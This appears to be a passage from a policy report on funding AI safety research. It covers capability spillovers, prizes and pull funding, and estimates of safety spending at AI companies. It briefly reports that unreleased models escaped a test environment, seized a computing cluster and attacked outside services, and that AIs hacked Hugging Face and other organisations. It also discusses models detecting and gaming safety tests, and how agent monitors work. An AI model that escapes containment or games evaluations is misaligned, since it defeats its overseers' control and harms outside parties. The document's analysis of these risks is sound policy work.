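If agents take over much of this work, chips will become scarcer relative to researchers, which would be a reason to reserve a share of compute rather than a share of money. The shortage of grantmakers would remain, though some people hope to ease it by paying for finished results.

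### Safety research that makes models more capable

Safety research can also make AI systems more capable, an effect called a capability spillover. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Before this training, a language model mainly continues text, so it may respond to a question with more questions. OpenAI used RLHF to train ChatGPT, whose success brought customers and investment to the whole industry.

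Training on people's ratings made models both safer and more useful, because people usually prefer answers that are competent and harmless. Ren and colleagues found that some of the best models without chat training beat many chat models on MT-Bench, a test of alignment with human preferences. A model can therefore score well on such a test through capability alone.

Whether RLHF was a net gain for safety depends partly on what would have happened without it. Its defenders can argue that companies would soon have found another way to make models follow instructions, because customers pay for models that do, and that companies will use a safety method that also improves the product. Critics can answer that even a short delay would have been valuable, and that ratings reward answers people approve of, though those answers may be false. Both sides rely on a guess about how quickly companies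 would have found a substitute, so RLHF doesn't settle how large spillovers are in general.

The effect of spillovers also depends on where the reserved money comes from. The AI Futures Project assumes that safety research advances capabilities a fifth as much as capability research does. On that assumption, the company with the $10 billion budget would cut its effective capability research by about 26% if it moved $3.1 billion from capabilities to safety, compared with 32% if there were no spillovers. If it kept its capability spending and added $4.7 billion of new safety money, its effective capability research would rise by about 10%. Whether a rule requires companies to move existing money or add new money therefore matters a great deal to someone who wants slower progress.

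Moving money from capability research to safety research would speed up capabilities only if the safety research advanced them more per dollar. This is unlikely on average, but an occasional safety discovery could advance them that much, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) may have done so.

Funders can reduce spillovers by choosing projects carefully. Ren and colleagues advise researchers to work on problems that will persist as models grow, rather than those that larger models are likely to solve anyway. On their figures, jailbreaks, sycophancy and dangerous knowledge look like good candidates, while tests of factual accuracy look like poor ones.

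A funder who followed the correlations too strictly would exclude research on overseeing models that may mislead their supervisors, which Bengio and colleagues consider essential. Scores on GPQA and QuALITY, two datasets used in oversight research, have correlations with capability of 78% and 89%. Ren and colleagues conclude that much of this research repackages capability work. The tests may instead be bad, since answering hard science questions is quite different from catching a more capable model in a lie. Ren and colleagues accept that existing tests do not isolate the safety problem, so a funder could reasonably pay for better tests before giving up on the area.

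### Falling behind rivals

A company that reserved a third of its research budget for safety while its rivals did not could lose customers and investors. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations in the trillions, and that they need better and better models to justify those valuations. She cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that spending on AI growth will exceed $7 trillion over the next five years. To profit from that spending, companies will have to outpace competitors and keep customers from switching to open-weight models, which anyone can download and which can be cheaper to run.

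Competition affects safeguards already in use as well as research budgets. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes OpenAI warning that the safeguards on its Astra model might interrupt legitimate work, while Anthropic told customers that its new models would intervene 85% less often on medical and biology questions. Fewer interruptions may simply mean that the safeguards have become more accurate. But customers notice interruptions straight away and cannot easily see how much risk a safeguard prevents, which puts a cautious company at a disadvantage.

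Binding every company to the rule would answer this objection within one country, because none could gain by spending less on safety. Foreign rivals could still catch up. Moving a third of research money to safety would slow US companies far less than a complete halt, but it is uncertain how much it would shrink their lead over China, which the AI Futures Project estimates at about a year.

Others would rather hold companies liable for the harm they cause. Mills reports that President Trump and others who expect AI to be safe point to the civil or criminal liability that companies could face for unsafe products. Under liability, each company can look for the cheapest way to prevent harm, and it gets no credit for useless research labeled as safety work. But liability does little to prevent disasters that would bankrupt the company.

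Mandatory testing would apply the same standard to every company before release, however much each had spent on safety. Mills describes two obstacles to it: companies now run thousands of partly autonomous agents, which are extremely difficult to audit in real time, and some outside evaluators have close ties to the industry or share its investors and funders. Current tests also cannot reliably rule out a dangerous capability.

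The Institute for Progress would wait for a defined risk threshold before pushing companies to move resources. Fist and colleagues want any policy to cost little if the risks prove small, to target only AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm, and to avoid putting cautious companies at a disadvantage. They also want existing AI to keep spreading, and they worry that a new regulator could misuse its power. A voluntary share would put cautious companies at a disadvantage because only they would pay. A compulsory one-third share avoids that problem, but it would be expensive if the risks were overstated, and it would apply to research on harmless products as well as the most dangerous systems.

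Until AI crosses a threshold, the institute would concentrate on preparation. It wants companies to publish more about how far they have automated their own research, and Congress to make them disclose any serious incidents and how they manage the risks. These disclosures would help regulators notice when a threshold was near. But Fist and colleagues also caution that automated research could speed up progress with little warning, in which case safety research that began at the threshold might finish too late. A government could adopt their plan and still fund a smaller amount of research now.

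### Doubts about the risk itself

Some people think the danger is too speculative, or too easy to manage, to justify a large share. Akshay Krishnaswamy, the chief architect of the software company Palantir, told Mills that people can work out, through willpower, how to make these models safe as they grow. Trump has said he will not slow AI down.

Fist and Khan take the danger more seriously, but they give several reasons why automated research might not lead to an explosion of progress. Companies could run short of compute or data, each gain could take more effort than the last, and skill at mathematics might not carry over to tasks without clear answers. They also point out that slower progress could delay new cures. If a company moved a third of its research budget to prevent a disaster that was never coming, patients and customers would bear some of the harm.

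Confidence that people can solve the problem is a weak reason not to pay them to work on it. Some loss of control has already happened. In July 2026, according to Fist and Khan, several unreleased OpenAI models broke out of their test environment together, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services. The incident was far from a catastrophe and doesn't prove that one will follow, but it makes the whole subject hard to dismiss as speculation.

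A sceptic who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a thousand might well want more safety research than companies fund now, because the possible losses are so large, but could still reject a one-third share. To support that share, the sceptic would also have to believe that the last few hundred million dollars of each company's contribution would reduce the risk enough to be worth the money.

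## The case for paying for results

Someone who doubts that the last few hundred million dollars of a reserved share would improve safety much could still support paying for results. A company can meet the rule by spending its reserved third on useless projects, whereas a funder who promises $50 million for a tool that finds hidden goals in AI models pays only if somebody builds one.

Paying for results also avoids some of the trouble with fixed shares. Nobody has to decide whether an engineer's week counts as safety research, because the funder pays for the finished tool. The funder also doesn't have to pick a winner in advance, which helps in a field with so few grantmakers. Teams can enter even if no grantmaker has heard of them or the funder thinks their approach is hopeless.

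The payment can also cover the gap between a project's value to society and its value to the company. In the earlier example, a company would not fund a $10 million project because it expected to save only $5 million. If it were sure of success, a promise of $6 million on delivery would be enough for it to go ahead. The funder could require the company to publish the result before being paid, so that its rivals could use it too.

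### What the funder has to know

The Center for Global Development (CGD), a think tank that works mainly on global poverty, argued for pull funding in an August 2026 post addressed to new philanthropists from the AI industry. It said pull funding works well when funders know what they need but not who can best supply it. Grants suit funders who can recognise good researchers but can't say in advance what those researchers will find.

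Buyers can pay far less for an innovation than it is worth. CGD values the capacity to make three billion courses of COVID-19 vaccine a year at about $5,800 per course, while buyers paid between $6 and $40. It lists externalities and copying by rivals among the causes, and both also hold back AI safety research. The post's author runs a group that designs pull mechanisms and is seeking funders for them, so the post is partly a sales pitch, though the economics behind it is much older.

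Wright (1983), in *The Economics of Invention Incentives*, compared patents, prizes and research contracts. Gallini and Scotchmer (2002), in *Intellectual Property*, credit him with the first formal treatment of how the choice should depend on who knows what. They first assume that everyone knows what each invention would cost and be worth. A government could then pick the best projects and pay for them on delivery out of taxes. It would not need patents, which let an inventor charge a monopoly price and so exclude buyers who would have paid more than the product costs to make.

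Patents are useful when only companies know the costs and benefits, because a company that chooses badly loses its own money. If the funder knows what an invention is worth but not what it will cost, a prize can motivate companies as well as a patent would, without the monopoly price. A contract lets the funder negotiate and deal only with the companies that seem most efficient, but requires more administration. Researchers keep a grant even if the project fails, but Gallini and Scotchmer think they rarely take the money and do nothing, because their next grant depends on what the last one produced.

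Brennan, Macauley and Whitefoot (2011) similarly conclude in *Prizes or Patents for Technology Procurement* that prizes fit a buyer who can specify the need but not the technology, while patents fit a buyer who can specify neither. They also think the buyer should bear more of the risk when research is less likely to be profitable, either by covering some costs in advance or by committing to a payment.

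Patents do little to encourage research on preventing rare AI disasters, since few customers will pay a monopoly price to protect other people. That leaves funders mainly with grants, contracts and prizes. A prize makes sense only if the funder can describe success well enough for someone else to check it.

The prize also has to cover the cost of failed attempts. *Procuring Knowledge* (Maurer and Scotchmer, 2003) gives the example of drug development, where the industry estimated that fewer than one effort in five succeeds. A reward that goes only to successes must then be at least five times the average cost of an attempt. If a safety project costs $10 million and has a one-in-five chance of working, a lone company needs a $50 million prize to break even on average. If five companies each made an independent attempt and a lottery chose the winner from those that succeeded, each would have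 about a 13% chance of winning and would need a prize of about $74 million to break even. The funder's chance of getting a result would rise from 20% to 67%, but the companies would have spent $50 million between them, some of it on duplicate work.

Prize money also arrives late. A large AI company can wait two years for it, but a university group usually can't pay salaries when it has only a one-in-five chance of winning. A funder who wants small teams to compete will probably have to give some of them grants first, or pay in stages.

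### A proposal for the European Union

*Safe AI Made in the EU* (2024) is the most developed plan for using pull funding to make AI safer. In this brief, Rehse, Valet and Walter of ZEW, an economic research institute in Mannheim, propose paying in stages. They divide policies into those that ban, tax or reward. They argue that the EU's AI Act and liability rules mostly ban or tax unsafe systems, while its funding programmes reward AI in general.

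The programme proposed by Rehse and colleagues would set a series of milestones, each requiring a certain level of safety and of usefulness. The first developer whose model reached a milestone would receive a fixed sum, and everyone could then compete for the next one, which would be harder and pay more. Companies, universities and other institutions could enter and use any technique. The EU could require entrants to be based in Europe or to release their models openly, but Rehse and colleagues would add such conditions only if doing so didn't weaken the incentives.

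Rehse and colleagues choose milestones because of how AI companies raised money for capabilities. Developers found that performance improves fairly predictably as models and datasets grow, a pattern known as scaling laws, and this made huge investments look less risky. Rehse and colleagues hope that a series of rewards would lead developers to find a similarly predictable path for safety, but they offer no evidence that such a path exists.

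Each milestone needs measures of both usefulness and safety, because a model could get the best safety score by never answering. For usefulness, they suggest public comparisons such as Chatbot Arena, a website where people judge models' answers in blind tests. For safety, they suggest adversarial testing, in which challengers try to make a model misbehave and validators judge how far they succeeded. They worry about Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it. For instance, if the test looked for forbidden words, a developer could train its model to avoid those words while still producing dangerous content. They expect a varied group of challengers to be harder to fool than a fixed list of questions.

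Their main example of a safety measure, factual correctness, is a poor choice for a first milestone. According to Ren and colleagues' figures, scores on tests of factual correctness mostly track general capability, so the EU could pay for progress that companies would have made anyway. Resistance to jailbreaks would be a better target.

It is unclear whether the EU has taken up the proposal. The brief does not specify a budget, a reward or which EU body would run the programme.

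### How choice-matching would set the reward

To set a reward, the EU would have to know the smallest sum for which developers would seriously compete, and developers have a reason to exaggerate it. Rehse and colleagues would ask them using choice-matching, a survey method for questions whose answers nobody can check. Cvitanić, Prelec and colleagues designed the method in *Honesty via Choice-Matching*. Each respondent answers the uncheckable question and also does a second task with real stakes. Their payoff depends partly on how people who gave the same answer did in the task.

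In the basic version, the second task is to predict how often other respondents will choose each answer. A respondent's score is λS + (1 − λ)S̄, where S is the accuracy of their own prediction, S̄ is the average accuracy of the others who gave the same answer, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1 that the organiser chooses. People who hold the same opinion tend to make similar predictions about how common it is. Lying therefore ties part of a respondent's score to predictions they think are less accurate than those of people who share their opinion.

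For the milestone reward, Rehse and colleagues would replace the prediction with an offer to buy AI chips. In a hypothetical example, six developers register, and the organiser asks each for the smallest reward that would make it compete and the most it would pay for a batch of chips. Two developers need $20 million and value the batch at $10 million, two need $50 million and value it at $20 million, and two need $100 million and value it at $30 million. The developers that need larger rewards value the chips more because more expensive research plans use more chips.

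The organiser then draws a random price for the batch between zero and $40 million. It tosses a coin to decide whether to compare this price with the developer's own limit or with the limit of another developer that named the same reward. If the price is below the chosen limit, the developer must buy the batch at that price.

The table gives the average gain for a developer that needs $50 million and values the batch at $20 million, when the organiser uses another developer's limit and the other five developers have answered honestly.

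| Reward it says it needs | Limit it borrows | What happens | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million (too low) | $10 million | It misses batches at $10–20 million that were worth buying | $3.75 million |
| $50 million (honest) | $20 million | It buys only when the price is below what the batch is worth to it | $5 million |
| $100 million (too high) | $30 million | It has to buy some batches at $20–30 million, more than they are worth to it | $3.75 million |

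Either lie costs $1.25 million when the organiser borrows a limit, which happens half the time, so lying costs about $0.6 million on average.

The random price is an addition to the ZEW plan, and it seems necessary. Rehse and colleagues would offer each developer the chips at the matched developer's limit. Under that rule, a developer in the example that understated its needs would get a $20 million batch for $10 million. The rule would discourage developers from exaggerating their needs, at least if they had to buy, but it would reward them for understating them.

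A random price doesn't solve a bigger problem, which is that these developers also hope to win the prize. The proof by Cvitanić and colleagues covers respondents who care only about what the survey pays them. If exaggerating raised the reward by $10 million, a developer with a one-in-five chance of winning would gain $2 million on average, about three times what the lie costs. The organiser would have to sell far more chips to keep developers honest. Developers could also agree to name high figures, as Rehse and colleagues acknowledge.

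The method also assumes that developers who need similar rewards value chips similarly. A company with its own data centres might need a large reward but have little use for another batch of chips. Choice-matching needs more respondents than possible answers, and at least one respondent has to choose each answer. Those conditions could be hard to meet if only European developers could enter, since Rehse and colleagues count fewer than a handful that compete internationally.

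There is little evidence on how well choice-matching works with money at stake. Zawojska and Krawczyk (2026), in *Choice-matching for incentive-compatible elicitation of stated preferences*, asked people in Warsaw how much extra tax they would pay for solar panels in public spaces. Those who answered under choice-matching named higher sums than those with no incentive. Zawojska and Krawczyk think this may count in the method's favour, but nobody knows what the respondents would have paid. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) discusses an earlier version of the study and concludes that it is not evidence for or against the method. It adds that respondents reported understanding the survey less well when it used choice-matching. AI companies could hire economists to explain the rules, but those economists could also look for ways to exploit them.

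Rehse and colleagues would accept a rough answer and, when in doubt, set the reward too high. This is sensible if the benefits are as large as they believe. The EU could run the rest of the programme without choice-matching by having its board of experts estimate the costs.

### Proposals from 2026

The most ambitious ideas from 2026 are much less developed. One is a prize of $100 million or more for reaching a hard but easily understood safety goal. Another is an advance market commitment (AMC) for products such as interpretability tools (which help people see how a model works inside), systems for outside audits, and secure computing clusters. Donors would top up the price AI companies paid for the first purchases. A third is a rolling set of bounties, worth $50,000 to $500,000 each, for results such as reproducing a paper's central claim or building a working benchmark.

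All three proposals appear in a single forum post, an essay competition entry whose author disclaims expertise in managing funds. The post doesn't specify the goal of the $100 million prize, which is the hardest part of designing it, or how much the AMC should spend. The bounties are closest to something a funder could start next month, because they are cheap and a second team can check whether a reproduction worked.

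In *Catalytic Regulation* (2026), Yonathan Arbel, a law professor at the University of Alabama, proposes a broader package for the US government. He thinks rewards are more realistic than mandates while American politicians worry about losing to China. Part of the package is push funding, such as a tax credit for safety research modelled on the one that encouraged drug companies to work on rare diseases. Other parts reward results. Customers would get a tax credit, perhaps 10% of what they spend, for using AI services that have passed a safety certification. Companies that led on safety would get priority in government purchasing. A presidential medal would go to about three organisations a year, on condition that they published some of their safety methods.

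The customer credit would also affect foreign developers, because they would need the certificate to compete on price in the American market. Arbel concedes that nobody yet has a full set of criteria for the certificate, and would start with common-sense requirements and update them once or twice a year. He also concedes that safety research is hard to tell apart from capability research, but argues that companies would not devise elaborate schemes to misuse a modest subsidy. However, companies could relabel capability research as safety research without an elaborate scheme. Arbel and his co-author Mirit Eyal deal with audits in a companion paper, which makes the tax credit the most worked-out part of the package.

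A search in October 2026 found no launched AMC for AI safety or verification hardware. CGD's post lists seven pull mechanisms that philanthropists could fund for a total of $10–12 billion, and AI safety isn't among them, although the post is about how to spend money made from AI. According to the post, AMCs remain rare 17 years after donors launched the first one, for a pneumococcal vaccine, because they are expensive, they take a long time to design, and few institutions can run them. CGD suggests a permanent "AMC bank" to write standard contracts, hold the money and arrange independent checks. Pull funding still requires skilled people to write the contracts, even if it may need fewer people to choose between applicants.

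### Can a funder write the test in advance?

The main objection is that the safety properties people care about most may be impossible to specify and test in advance. A funder might want a model that would never deceive its supervisors, even if it could get away with it. A test can show only how the model behaves while being tested, which a capable model may be able to detect. The funder would then be paying for a model that passes the test, and a larger reward would give developers more reason to look for the easiest way to pass.

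Rare failures are hard to detect even when the developer is honest and the model can't recognise a test. If a model fails disastrously once in a million uses, 10,000 random tests will miss the fault 99% of the time. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in a million, a tester would need about three million tests without a failure, and those tests would have to resemble real use. Adversarial testers can do better by searching for weak points, but if they find nothing, the model may still have a fault they didn't think of.

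A funder could let expert judges refuse a model that passed the test by a trick. But Maurer and Scotchmer point out that a prize motivates people only if they believe the sponsor will pay, which requires that a court or some other enforcer be able to check at least something about the result. A precise test is easy to enforce but also easy to game, and using a vaguer standard to prevent gaming makes it easier for the sponsor to avoid paying. Gallini and Scotchmer raise the same worry about vaccine prizes, and add that a sponsor may pay for the first acceptable product just before a better one arrives. A funder could catch some tricks by holding back half the money until a model had been in use for a year, but this would make the prize worth less to a team that needs cash.

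Maurer and Scotchmer also distinguish needs that everyone knows about from ideas that only one person may have. A sponsor can announce a prize for meeting a known need, but it can reward the discovery of a danger that nobody had thought of only afterwards, as the Nobel prizes do for discoveries. Much of the research that Bengio and colleagues want, on failures that are so far only theoretical, is of this second kind. Grants suit it better, because the researcher proposes the question.

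Supporters of pull funding can reply that funders can specify many narrower products. One could build on Hubinger's project at Anthropic, which set out to build a version of Claude with a hidden goal. A funder could train 100 models, give half of them secret goals, and pay for a tool that identified at least 45 of those 50 while wrongly flagging no more than two of the others. (These numbers are invented.) The funder would know the right answers, and could train a fresh set of models for each entrant so that nobody could prepare for particular ones. A tool might still find planted goals but miss those that arose on their own in training, so the funder would have to vary how it planted the goals.

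Verification hardware is another candidate. The Institute for Progress's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* describes demand from several kinds of buyer. AI developers want to prove claims about their models without revealing secrets, data centres want to show that their customers' work stays confidential, and customers want to know that they are getting the model they paid for. The paper compares the AI market to the market for used cars before the odometer. A funder could specify what the device must record, how much it may slow the chips and how long it must withstand a team of paid attackers. An advance market commitment would suit this hardware better than a single prize, because the device is useful only if many data centres install it.

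Narrower products, however, solve less of the safety problem. A device that proves which model a data centre is running doesn't show that the model is safe, and even with a lie detector for AI, someone would still have to decide what to do with a model that lies. Someone also has to invent the tests before a funder can offer money for passing them, and that work will mostly need grants or salaries.

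## How much goes to safety now, compared with capabilities

How hard it would be for a company to give safety a third of its research budget depends on how much it spends on safety already. A company could measure this in dollars, chips or people, and the results may differ, because a researcher who studies one small part of a model may need few chips, while a single large training run can need thousands. The best figures so far are for compute and come from one company.

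### Anthropic's 6%

Anthropic used about 6% of its AI R&D compute for safety work in the week from 13 to 20 July, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released on 17 September 2026. For research driven by AI agents, the share was about 12%. Safety work includes alignment (making models behave as people intend), interpretability and evaluations, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026).

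Anthropic counted compute as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally, and calls its figures conservative for that reason, according to Soni in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. This could leave out a fair amount of useful research. If 10 of every 100 units of research compute served both aims equally, splitting them evenly would raise the safety share from 6% to 11%, and counting them all as safety would raise it to 16%. Even if all such work counted as safety, it would have to take up more than 27 of the 100 units to bring Anthropic's share to a third on its own. The rule also covers only work that helps both aims equally. Most mixed projects probably lean a little one way, and somebody at the company has to decide which.

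The 12% figure may be less encouraging than it looks, because the agents' safety share could exceed the overall share even if nobody favoured safety when assigning work to agents. The largest training runs use a great deal of compute, and if Anthropic doesn't class them as agent-driven, they lower the overall share without affecting the agents' share. The two figures also allow a rough estimate of safety's share of the remaining research compute. That share would be about 4% if agents drove a quarter of all research compute, and almost zero if they drove half.

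Anthropic points out that safety research usually needs less compute than training the largest models. A team looking for hidden goals can often study an existing model, while a team that wants a more capable model eventually has to train one. A company could therefore employ many safety researchers and still give them a small fraction of its chips. This makes 6% look less low, but it also means that reserving a third of research compute for safety could be much harder than reserving a third of research staff.

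### Why one week may mislead

Safety's share of research compute in a single week can be misleading, because large training runs temporarily raise the total. Suppose that safety teams use 6 units of compute every week. During a big training run, when all research together uses 100 units, their share is 6%. If the run ends and the company moves 40 of those units to serving customers, their share rises to 10%, although they use no more compute than before.

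The July week also came before several embarrassing disclosures. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its AI had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude had hacked three organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Anthropic found its incidents by reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs. The companies may well have changed their priorities in response, in which case the July figure is out of date.

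Anthropic has since postponed training its next frontier model from November to January, as Amodei announced on 30 November. A sample from a week in December would fall before the run started, so it could show a higher safety share even with no extra safety experiments.

There is no particular reason to think that Anthropic chose a flattering week, since 6% is not an impressive figure. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the company plans to publish its measurements regularly, and averages over several months would remove most of the distortion from training runs. The company also wants outside evaluators working inside it to monitor the figures. For now, "about 6%" is best read as one company's own estimate for one summer week, and it could easily have been 4% or 10% at another time of year.

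### From research compute to all compute

The 6% leaves out the chips that serve customers. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI, estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on compute for customers in 2025, out of total expenses of $9.7 billion. The total follows from reports in The Information, a technology news site, that Anthropic expected to lose $5.2 billion on revenue of $4.5 billion. The reported gross margin was 40%, so serving customers cost the other 60% of revenue, or $2.7 billion.

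These numbers are rough. They rest on a company projection that The Information described as "optimistic", though it dates from December, when most of the year's spending had already happened. Epoch AI also assumed that the reported training costs were all R&D compute and that the cost of serving customers was all compute. It had better data for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to publish detailed accounts when they went public in January 2026.

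On these estimates, research took about 60% of Anthropic's compute in 2025. If the split was similar in July 2026, safety received about 3.6% of the company's total compute, other research about 57%, and customers about 40%. Gan's scenario was fairly close to these figures, though its 5% for safety was somewhat high.

The AI Futures Project's proposals would reserve a share of all compute for safety. Anthropic would have to increase its safety compute by nearly 40% to reach the trial minimum of 5%, and would need about seven times as much as it uses now to reach 25%.

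6% of $4.1 billion is about $250 million. This estimate is rough because it applies a share from 2026 to spending from 2025, and the 2026 figure is probably larger because Anthropic has grown quickly. It also leaves out salaries. About $2.9 billion of Anthropic's expenses in 2025 went to things other than compute, but it is unclear how much of that paid for research, let alone safety research.

Salaries could change the answer considerably. Imagine a company that spends $4 billion on research compute and $1 billion on researchers' pay, and gives safety 6% of the compute and 20% of the pay. Safety gets $240 million of compute and $200 million of pay, which is about 9% of the research budget. The company could truthfully report that safety gets 6%, 9% or 20% of its research resources. (These numbers are invented, apart from the 6%.)

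Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that companies track how researchers divide their time and what share of R&D spending goes to capital, such as chips, instead of labour. They want to find out how far AI is automating AI research, and whether this speeds up capabilities more than safety. The same data would let an outsider convert a share of compute into a share of spending, which nobody can do reliably for Anthropic today.

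### Monitoring is not research

A company can spend heavily on keeping its systems safe without doing any safety research. According to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI said in August 2026 that its new safety monitoring added about 20% to its compute costs. If a company used 100 units of compute for research and added 20 more to monitor it, monitoring would take 17% of the new total. If the company counted that monitoring as safety research, it would be halfway to a one-third share for safety without running any new experiments.

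Anthropic's monitoring is one example of how the compute is used. In August, about 30,000 agents at a time were doing research and engineering on the company's most-used internal platform, and an automated monitor checked every action before the agent could take it. The monitor checked more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000. A separate system reviews transcripts of what agents have already done. According to Mint, it flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these reach a person.

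Monitoring AI agents is valuable, and it may have prevented more harm this year than any research paper. But its cost rises with the number of agents, most of which are probably helping to build more capable models. If monitoring counted towards a reserved share, a company that doubled its use of agents in capability research could report a large increase in safety spending.

Journalists have already confused monitoring with research. Ghaffary writes in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that between 6 and 12% of Anthropic's computing resources went toward "safety monitoring", depending on the type of research. The figures are shares of R&D compute, not all compute, and Infobae lists only research and testing among the work they cover. Ghaffary's figures and OpenAI's 20% can't show which company does more for safety, though a reader might conclude from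 them that OpenAI does about two or three times as much as Anthropic.

### How many people work on safety

Mint's opinion piece *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* puts the number of people whose job is to make AI systems safe at just a few hundred. Multiplying Hazell's count of grantmakers by Abramovitch's ratio of 28 people to each grantmaker gives roughly 800 to 1,700 people for the whole field, and may still miss many researchers.

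Both numbers could be right, because the field also includes people at universities, nonprofits and government institutes. Headcounts also depend on job titles. Someone who trains a model to refuse dangerous requests might be on a safety team at one company and a product team at another, so the two companies would report different safety headcounts for the same work.

The clearest recent change in staffing is at Anthropic. In his 30 November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei wrote that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety projects and was moving more than 100 others. Mathur writes in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the first group came mainly from the teams responsible for pre-training (the first and largest stage of training), reinforcement learning and inference (running finished models). The second group includes some senior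 technical leaders, and Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* also describes its members as technical staff.

These reassignments are significant in a field this small. One company moved about as many people as the MATS training programme takes in a single round, and they already know how to work on the largest models. Producing 100 experienced researchers through fellowships takes much longer. Because the reassigned staff came from teams that build and run those models, the company's capability work also lost people, at least for a time.

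The reassignments don't show what share of the technical staff works on safety, because that also depends on the total size of the staff. A hundred people would be 10% of a staff of 1,000 but only about 3% of a staff of 3,000. The reassigned people also went to projects on security, monitoring and safeguards, not just alignment. Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, is replacing outside software with its own, and has built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. All this makes it harder to steal a dangerous model, but it also protects Anthropic's trade secrets, so the company would have good commercial reasons to do much of it anyway.

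It is reasonable to count all of the reassigned staff when judging whether Anthropic is taking more care, but a measure of whether it is doing more safety research should include only those who went to alignment and similar projects, which could be well under 100 people.

Headcounts may also become less useful as agents take over more of the work. By August, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, meaning that it could complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. In February, the share was less than 1%. If the 30,000 agents divided their time in the same way as the compute for agent-driven research, about 3,600 of them would have been working on safety at any moment, several times the number of people in the opinion piece's estimate. The comparison is loose because an agent isn't equivalent to a researcher, and the compute figures are from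 July while the agent count is from August. It still shows that a company could greatly expand its safety work, or cut it, without changing its headcount.

Counting money, compute or staff misses some of what a company gives up for safety. Amodei described the six-week delay as substantial, because the leading US companies are often only a few months apart. Anthropic also plans to try waiting 14 days before it uses its newest frontier models to develop more powerful ones. If the company loses customers because of a delay, that might be a larger sacrifice than several years of safety research, but it wouldn't count as safety spending.

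### Counting papers

Before Anthropic's disclosure, people often estimated the safety share by counting publications, as in the 1–3% that Bengio and colleagues cite. These estimates cover the whole field, including the many academics who work on medical imaging or recommendation systems, so they aren't much of a guide to what the largest companies do.

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* covers 59 blog posts from OpenAI (2016–2025), 86 from Anthropic (2021–2025) and 233 papers from Google DeepMind, whose index starts in 2023. A language model read each title and assigned probabilities that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. The analysis then counted each item as safety or not, and fitted a curve for each company to estimate how its safety share had changed over time.

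The method takes little work and anyone can repeat it, whereas outsiders can't reproduce Anthropic's compute figures. But a title is weak evidence about a project that serves both safety and capabilities, and the small samples leave wide margins of error. OpenAI averages about six posts a year, so two or three more on safety could greatly change a year's result. According to the analysis, differences between Google DeepMind and the other two companies should be given little weight, because adding a paper to an index is not the same as publishing a blog post about it.

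Published work also tends to make a company look more focused on safety than it is. A company has reasons to publish its safety findings, which improve its reputation and help others avoid accidents, and to keep its best capability findings secret. In a count of publications, a safety paper that took two people a month counts as much as a training method that took 50 people a year. Most of a company's blog posts could therefore be about safety even if safety gets only 6% of its research compute.

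### Money from outside the companies

Philanthropists and governments spend far less than the companies. Coefficient Giving expects to direct about $1 billion from its main donor to AI grants in 2026, but that total includes policy work and training as well as research. The UK's Alignment Project has about $36 million (£27 million at $1.33 to the pound), roughly the same as Redwood Research's grant.

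According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that compute would cost the company $50 billion in 2026, three times as much as the year before. That is about $137 million a day. The Alignment Project's whole budget would pay for about six hours of that compute, and Coefficient's AI grants for the year would pay for about a week. KTVU reports that Anthropic's IPO in November raised $81 billion, and 1% of that would nearly equal a year of Coefficient's AI grants.

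These comparisons are a little unfair to outside funders. Much of OpenAI's compute serves customers, and a university group studying a small, freely available model needs far less compute. Outside researchers can also publish findings that a company would prefer to keep quiet. Still, outside money can't bring total safety spending anywhere near a third. If Coefficient doubled its grants, the extra $1 billion would equal 2% of the $50 billion OpenAI expects to spend on compute in a year.

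Adding up the spending of companies, governments and philanthropists also risks counting some of it twice. AI companies help to fund the Alignment Project, for example, so their contributions could appear in both their own safety budgets and the project's.

Much larger gifts may be coming. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi writes that Amodei defended the company's record partly by citing a recent "5% stock contribution to a public benefit fund". If this means 5% of the company's shares, it would be worth $19 billion even at Anthropic's February valuation of $380 billion. The fund could spend any share of that on safety research, including none. The same post lists complaints from a critic, Nathan Calvin, who mentions Anthropic's deals for $500 billion in compute.

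### Where a ratio of 10,000 to 1 comes from

Reasonable figures can give almost any ratio of capabilities spending to safety spending, depending on what counts as each. People who want more safety research sometimes quote dramatic ratios, such as $10,000 to $1.

| Counted as capability spending | Counted as safety spending | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All investment in AI growth, about $1.4 trillion a year | The Alignment Project, about $36 million | 39,000 to 1 |
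| All investment in AI growth, about $1.4 trillion a year | Coefficient's AI grants, about $1 billion a year | 1,400 to 1 |
| OpenAI's compute in 2026, $50 billion | The Alignment Project, about $36 million | 1,400 to 1 |
| OpenAI's compute in 2026, $50 billion | Coefficient's AI grants, about $1 billion a year | 50 to 1 |
| The other 94% of Anthropic's research compute | The 6% that went to safety | 16 to 1 |
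| The other 88% of compute for Anthropic's agent-driven research | The 12% that went to safety | 7 to 1 |

The $1.4 trillion is the yearly average of Goldman Sachs's estimate of $7 trillion over five years. A ratio of 10,000 to 1 would then put safety spending at $140 million, about a seventh of Coefficient's AI grants. Someone could reach that figure by counting only outside grants for technical research, and perhaps only some of those.

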